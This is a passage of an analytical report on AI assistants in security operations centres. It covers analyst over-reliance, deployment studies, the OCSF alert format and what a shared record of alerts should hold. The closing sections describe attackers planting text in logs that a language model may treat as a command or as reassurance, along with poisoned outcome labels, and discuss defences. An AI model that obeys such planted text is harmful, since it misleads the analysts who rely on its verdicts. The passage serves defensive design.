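The three main users said the companion saved them 40% of their time, half of it, or ten minutes per ticket. Two of them had median closing times below their earlier estimates for manual work: 9.9 minutes against 10 to 20, and 7.6 minutes against about 15. The third had a median of 20.6 minutes, having estimated 8 for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The measured times include interruptions, which makes the companion look slower than it was. But the analysts chose which tickets to give it, and may have picked ones that suited it.

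The two builders had earlier timed themselves on eight real tickets, working each one both by hand and with the companion. They reported a time saving of about 40%, but it depended heavily on the order. The companion was 56% faster when they worked by hand first, but only 4% faster when they used it first, because they already knew the case by the time they worked it by hand. On first attempts alone, tickets took an average of 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the companion, a saving of 37%, but this compares different tickets, with only four in each group.

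None of these figures separates the time an analyst spent checking the draft from the time the companion took to write it. The researchers could calculate both times from their records, since the companion logs the timing of each run and the ticketing system records when the analyst closed the ticket. An analyst who filed a draft 30 seconds after it appeared probably didn't check it closely.

### Did the analysts rely on it too much?

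Banstola and colleagues write that their observations seem to ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much. The analysts were suspicious until they saw the screenshots, changed verdicts and recommendations they disagreed with, and caught several mistakes.

The analysts' changes to the verdicts are decent evidence that they read the drafts, but 34 of the 36 changes made the alert look less serious, and analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts. The malware hash, the invented subdomain and the supposed SQL injection were also errors that made harmless activity look like an attack. The study has no example of an analyst catching an attack that the companion had called benign.

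There may have been none to catch. Experts who correctly recognized harmless activity would have produced this pattern, but so would analysts who closed tickets too readily. The planted attacks in Microsoft's phishing trial showed that the danger lies in the benign verdicts.

Nobody independently reinvestigated the 108 tickets. The researchers acknowledge that the analysts can't judge the companion's accuracy because they had read its reasoning, and suggest hiring others to redo some of the work. Even if these new reviewers confirmed all 38 benign verdicts, the result could rule out only error rates above roughly 8%.

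It is unclear from the logs whether analysts trusted the companion too much. They filled in missing evidence by hand on 12 tickets and reran 14 from the start, but on 91 tickets they sent the companion no message after the opening request. Near the end of the study, one of the heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That could reflect well-earned trust, but it also means the analyst was getting less practice investigating without it.

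The setting also favored caution, because the users were volunteers with more experience than their colleagues and used an experimental tool at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues point out that trust may change if a SOC officially approves the system. New analysts on a busy night shift, told that management had vetted the tool, would be a much harder test of whether users stay cautious.

### Evidence from other deployments

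*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of a more limited tool. It covers 3,090 queries that analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Analysts most often asked for explanations of commands, followed by help with wording (22% of queries) and with code (11%). They asked for a judgment, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries.

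Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make the decision themselves. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 had no access to the company's internal systems or the internet, and analysts were not allowed to paste in confidential data, so it made little sense to ask it for a verdict on a whole alert. Its explanations of commands also often pointed out suspicious behavior, so analysts could get something close to a verdict without asking for one. At the university, every draft contained a verdict whether the analyst wanted it or not.

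Usage at eSentire was uneven. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, and 34 of the 45 analysts used the tool only a little. Three people stopped soon after an apparent failure, one of them after two wrong answers in a row, while two others ran into errors and kept using the tool for months. The study didn't measure whether GPT-4's answers were correct, so it can't show whether the people who stopped or those who continued judged the tool better.

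CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a news release from the Australian science agency that analyzed the data, quotes a researcher saying that this way of working "builds trust". The paper states only that repeated use suggests trust, and that the logs aren't enough to confirm it. In a follow-up using two years of data, CSIRO plans to compare the logs with analysts' own accounts.

A deployment at a multinational company began much like the university's. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of remote fieldwork with 18 participants, during which two doctoral students built several AI tools. One tool wrote log searches. Its examples came almost entirely from a vendor's website, and it couldn't read the alert, so it filled its searches with generic or invented values.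 Analysts disliked it. The researchers then added a box for pasting in logs, and the SOC's director told analysts to contribute searches from their own work. Analysts later reported using the tool more often.

In both places, analysts resisted a tool until its builders adapted it to how they already worked. The two studies are not fully independent, because the University of South Florida took part in both. Screenshots made the companion's existing results easier to check, whereas real logs and local examples probably made the search tool's output more accurate. Either change can give an analyst good reason to rely more on a tool, but the usage figures look the same in both cases.

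Commercial figures have this problem on a larger scale. In *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024), Microsoft reports a "positive" response rate of 89% for a system that had made millions of recommendations. The rate depends on whether users confirmed or dismissed a recommendation, so a wrong recommendation counts as a success if the user confirmed it.

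Hahn and colleagues cite one deployment in which Nyre-Yu and others did examine accuracy. Analysts made little use of the explanations of AI output, and their accuracy did not improve.

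## What a single source of truth would have to hold

The university's SOC had most of the facts about its tunnel alerts, but in separate places. The tickets held the final verdicts, and the companion's logs held the doubts that analysts had removed. Nobody had established how many earlier tunnel alerts were attacks. A single source of truth would bring such facts together, but the phrase can mean at least three things, and a SOC may have one without the other two.

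### Evidence, format and history

A single source of truth can be a shared store of raw evidence, where every tool and analyst looks up the same log entries. This helps an analyst check whether a statement is true. If one tool traces the tunnel to a student's laptop and another to a printer, the analyst can open the lease record that both should have used and see which one got it wrong.

"Single source of truth" may also mean a shared format, in which every tool writes its alerts with the same field names, units and labels. This helps analysts interpret an alert, for example by showing whether 14:01 is local time. It can't show that the contents are true, because false claims can be written in the same format.

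A shared history records each tool's conclusions about past alerts, the analyst's decisions and what turned out to be true. An analyst needs it to judge how far to rely on a tool's next verdict, because the evidence and format for one alert don't show how often the tool has been right.

Vendors have put a lot of work into shared formats. Each SOC has to build its own history, and that takes much longer.

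### How a common format works

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is an open-source format for security data. Amazon Web Services uses it for findings in its Security Hub service, according to *Security Hub and the Open Cybersecurity Findings Format (OCSF)*. Cisco's *XDR Detection Findings* describes a product that exports alerts in OCSF, with separate fields for severity, confidence and supporting evidence. OCSF has competitors. IETF's *IDMEFv2* (2026) is a draft for another format and names four more that SIEM products use.

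Someone has to translate each tool's alerts into the OCSF format. As Agbabian (2024) explains in a guide to the format, the translator matches the tool's fields to OCSF's fields and the tool's labels to numbered values. If an alert lacks a required value, the translator normally enters 0, for "Unknown". If a label has no equivalent, the translator enters 99, for "Other", and keeps the original label as text.

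The tunnel alert's label, "Warning", isn't one of OCSF's severity levels, which run from "Informational" to "Fatal". A careful translator would enter 99, the code for "Other", and keep the original word. Someone who wanted a tidier queue might choose "Medium" instead, but OCSF defines that level as a situation that requires action, which the rule's author may never have meant.

*Detection Finding*, a copy of OCSF's alert definition published by the security data company Tenzir, lists severity and confidence separately. OCSF requires severity and defines it as the effort and expense of resolving the event. It only recommends confidence, which concerns the accuracy of the rule that raised the alert. Low confidence means the rule is broad and may flag harmless activity. A third field, impact, covers the harm an attack could do and is optional. An alert can therefore follow the format without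 estimating either harm or likelihood.

The separate fields are still better than one blended score, because an analyst can see which quantity is high. But they only work if everyone uses the same definitions, and the definitions have changed. Query's *Detection Finding*, another vendor's version of the schema, has a now-deprecated field that defined confidence as a percentage for how sure the tool was of the severity. A SOC that compares alerts from different years needs to know which schema version each one follows, and OCSF requires every event to include that version number.

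Times are easier to standardize. OCSF can store the time as the tool wrote it alongside a normalized time in UTC that corrects for differences between computers' clocks. In the university's backdoor case, the alert was in UTC and the lease record was in US Eastern time. With normalized times, an analyst would see immediately that the lease entry came 84 seconds after the alert.

OCSF can also list an event's addresses, file names and similar items in one place, with the field each came from. This lets an analyst search for an address without knowing which field contains it. The list might also have helped with the companion's malware error, because it could show that the hash came from the alert's reference notes and not from a file on the computer.

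In AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, Rod Wallace, who led the founding of OCSF, claims that AI doesn't misinterpret data in this format because the definitions are consistent. This goes too far, because the LLM that kept flagging nightly backups as data theft needed the backup schedule, which consistent field names would not have supplied.

The format also has limited support so far for recording AI verdicts. Version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added fields for the AI model and the messages it exchanges. lmodel, which republishes the schema, lists these fields for events such as database activity and running programs, but not for alerts. A SOC would have to use a linked event or its own extension to record which model judged an alert.

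AWS expected the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, to ratify OCSF as a standard by June 2026. In late August, ITU's *X.icd-schemas* (2026) still proposed a tenth revision of the draft, and ITU (2026) lists a Russian submission about "critical issues" in the draft.

### Two alerts with the same labels

Suppose a network sensor rates an alert "severe" and describes the rule behind it as "reliable". A tool on employees' laptops rates another alert 8 out of 10 for severity and 85 out of 100 for confidence. The SOC translates both into OCSF, then looks up past alerts that had the same ratings and that analysts have since reinvestigated. The numbers are invented:

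| | Network alert | Laptop alert |
|---|---|---|
| Severity in OCSF | 4 (High) | 4 (High) |
| Confidence in OCSF | 3 (High) | 3 (High) |
| Reinvestigated past alerts | 400 | 200 |
| Real attacks among them | 8 | 60 |
| Share of real attacks | 2% | 30% |

Both translations are reasonable, but the laptop alert is 15 times as likely to be an attack. With the 9% threshold used earlier, the analyst should escalate the laptop alert and close the network alert. An analyst who saw only the two OCSF labels would have no reason to treat the alerts differently.

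To compare the two alerts, an analyst needs the last three rows of the table, which come from the SOC's history. A finer confidence scale wouldn't be enough. OCSF has an optional field for a numerical score, but defines it as the score "as reported by the event source", so the laptop tool's 85 would stay 85 even though only 30% of such alerts were attacks.

### The record for one alert

The record below would combine evidence, format and history for the tunnel alert. The alert's time and label are real, and the other entries are examples. The last column shows whether OCSF's alert definition has a dedicated field for each part.

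| Part of the record | Example for the tunnel alert | Field in OCSF |
|---|---|---|
| Original event | The sensor's entry for 14:01 UTC on July 6, 2026, labeled "Warning" | Raw data |
| Time and source of each lookup | Lease records, searched at 14:20 UTC | Enrichments |
| Query text | The internal address, from 13:00 to 14:01 UTC | None |
| Empty results | Reputation service searched successfully, no entry for the server | None |
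| Model and prompt version | Model release 3, prompt version 12 | None for alerts |
| Tool score and verdict | No confidence figure, AI verdict "uncertain" | Confidence score, verdict |
| Past outcomes for this type | 60 closed as benign, 5 of them reinvestigated and found harmless | None |
| Analyst's decision and reason | Closed as benign after the owner confirmed running the tunnel for a course | Verdict, comment |

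The source of truth should hold a full copy of the original event, because a link stops working when the SOC deletes old logs. OCSF makes raw data optional, so a SOC can't assume that every vendor includes it. Without the original event, nobody can check whether the translation into OCSF changed or dropped something.

The time of each lookup matters because the answers change. A server that no reputation service lists at 14:20 may be on several lists by evening. A reviewer who reads the ticket the next day could then wrongly conclude that the analyst ignored a warning. In the version of OCSF that Agbabian describes, each event records only the time of its latest change, so after four lookups only the time of the last one would remain.

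The query text lets an analyst check whether an empty result came from a faulty search.

The prompt version is easy to overlook. Some analysts at the university wrote their own prompts, so they were in effect using different tools. A single accuracy rate for "the companion" would average over all of these tools and might not be accurate for any of them.

If an analyst changes the severity a tool assigned, the record should keep both values. OCSF has a group of fields that separates the vendor's original values from later changes.

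Past outcomes are only as reliable as the investigations behind them. In the example, analysts closed all 60 earlier tunnel alerts as benign, but the SOC has verified only five. Those five were harmless, but with so few checked, a third of tunnel alerts could still be attacks.

OCSF's verdicts for the final decision include "Benign", "False Positive", "Test" and "Insufficient Data". "Insufficient Data" would let an analyst stop work on an alert without deleting the doubt, as happened on 26 of the university's tickets. The record should also show whether the analyst had seen the AI's verdict before deciding. If so, the analyst's agreement is weaker evidence that the verdict was right.

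Software can fill in almost all of this. The analyst only has to write the decision and the reason, much as they already do in a closing report.

### Design proposals and what has been tested

Several proposals describe what analysts should see or how much an AI should do alone. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2025) comes closest to the record above. It proposes an "evidence package" for each decision, with the signals behind a score, the uncertainty, the data sources and model version, further checks to make, and the likely side effects of any action.

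For triage, they would add one quick check that could prove the AI wrong, which for the tunnel alert might be a message to the device's owner. They would also replace a bare confidence score with reasons for doubt, such as missing data, unfamiliar activity or conflicting signals, and have analysts choose a short reason whenever they override the AI.

These are sensible ideas, but Chowdhury and Tanvir state that their framework is conceptual and report no experiments. Their later simulation on network data tested cutoffs for escalation, not the evidence package. One of their examples also shows how easily severity and confidence get mixed up. When a company installs new software on many computers at once and a tool flags them all, they suggest lowering the severity and adding a "change window likely" tag. The installation makes an attack a less likely explanation for the alerts, but it doesn't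 reduce the harm an attack would do.

A record is useful only if people write good reasons in it. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, studied how practitioners judge reports on alerts. They drew on 13 public guidelines and interviewed 15 people from eight organizations, most with at least five years of experience. Their criteria include a clear conclusion, concrete next steps in order of priority, accurate facts with explicit assumptions, and local context such as what a device is for.

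A closing note that reads "student device, benign" would not meet several of these requirements. For example, it leaves out the assumption that the student, not an intruder, set up the tunnel.

Okada and colleagues then built a system in which an LLM rates reports against the criteria. They report that it matched experienced practitioners' judgments better than existing methods and gave more useful feedback. This tests whether a model can recognize reports that experts like. A well-argued report with the wrong verdict could still score highly, so a SOC's record also needs to include the outcome.

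Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, address how much an AI should do without approval. They define five levels, from Level 0, where analysts do everything by hand, to Level 4, where people mainly audit. At Level 2 the AI prepares an action and waits for approval, and at Level 3 it acts alone on defined tasks and involves analysts only in exceptional cases. A formula sets the degree of autonomy, A:

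A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the task's complexity, R its risk and T the analyst's trust, all between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. Trust is itself a weighted average:

T = α₁E + α₂P + α₃(1 − U)

Here E is how well the AI explains itself, P its past performance and U its uncertainty.

The formula can let an AI with a mediocre record act alone on a very risky task, largely because it explains itself well and sounds sure. For example, a mediocre record (P = 0.5), excellent explanations (E = 0.9) and low uncertainty (U = 0.1) give a T of 0.77 with equal weights. For a task with complexity and risk of 0.9 and λs of 0.5, A is then 0.79, which is Level 3. At T = 1, risk and complexity have no effect on A. Models often write persuasive reasons for wrong answers, so past performance should limit autonomy however good the explanations are.

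Mohsin and colleagues tested CyberAlly, an assistant based on OpenAI's models, in war games on a simulated port. Four attackers targeted systems such as depth sensors and a conveyor belt, and ten defenders worked with the assistant, mostly at Level 2. The team reports that false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigations from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes.

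The case study describes no second team that faced the same attacks without CyberAlly, so practice may explain part of the improvement. It also doesn't report how many attacks were missed, and an assistant can halve false positives by discarding alerts too readily. Mohsin and colleagues report no measured values of T or A, so the exercise did not test the formulas.

### Objections to sharing one record

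A shared record can spread one error to every tool. Suppose a SOC's device register is wrong about 2% of devices. Three tools that use it will all be wrong about the same devices, and their agreement will look like confirmation. If each tool had its own register, with the same error rate but independent errors, all three would be wrong about fewer than one device in 100,000. They would conflict on about 6% of devices, which would be a nuisance but would alert analysts to possible errors.

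But a SOC has to correct a shared error only once. If every verdict links to its evidence, the SOC can also find every earlier verdict that relied on the wrong entry. A shared register seems worth having, as long as someone regularly checks a sample of entries against an outside source, such as the device's owner.

The risk is greater when tools add their own conclusions to the record. A guide by Tenzir shows how to store a language model's summary of an alert in OCSF's enrichments field, which can also hold lookups from outside databases. The next tool could then treat the summary as independent evidence. An append-only ledger like AIDA's would preserve the earlier entries but wouldn't keep a false one out. Each entry therefore needs a label showing whether it is a log record, a lookup result or a model's inference.

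Merging several tools' scores into one hides disagreement between them. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, and so do two scores of 0.5. In the first case, the analyst should find out what one tool detected and the other missed. In the second, both tools need more evidence. Such disagreements are worth investigating because the approaches tested in ALERT-BENCH often missed different attacks.

Analysts don't have time to study five scores for every alert, which is a fair argument for merging them. A SOC can sort the queue by the merged score, keep the separate scores in the record, and flag alerts on which the tools strongly disagree.

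A history of outcomes can also contain analysts' past mistakes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tunnel alerts were attacks, but analysts recognized only two. The recorded attack rate would be 0.2%, when the true rate was 1%. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, escalation is justified above an attack rate of about 0.5%, so analysts relying on the record would close alerts they should escalate. An AI that learned from this history would recommend closing more of them, and each closure would add another "benign" label to the history.

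CyberAlly's design carries this risk because it adds analysts' decisions and feedback to its knowledge base. Chowdhury and Tanvir warn of such loops and add that attackers could stage harmless-looking outcomes to influence the labels. They recommend recording where each label came from and not letting a system retrain itself. A SOC could also calculate attack rates only from the blind reinvestigations suggested earlier, which would leave fewer but more reliable cases.

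Attackers can also influence the evidence. Chowdhury and Tanvir list altered logs, shifted timestamps and suppressed events among the ways to mislead a security AI and the analyst who relies on it. Even an outsider without access to the logs chooses some of the text in them, such as domain names and file names. A language model reads this text along with its instructions and may treat it as a command or as reassurance, like the false notes in Liu and Gao's tests. In a shared store, one misleading entry could reach every tool that reads from the store.

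No single defense is enough. The software can mark outside text as untrusted, but that text may still influence a model's output. Restricting an agent to functions that can't change anything, as the university did, limits the damage to a wrong verdict. Integrity checks can reveal altered or missing entries, and the analyst can compare entries with records from a second system. AI tools should also have no permission to edit or delete the original events, so that an analyst who doubts a verdict can check it against evidence that no model has changed.
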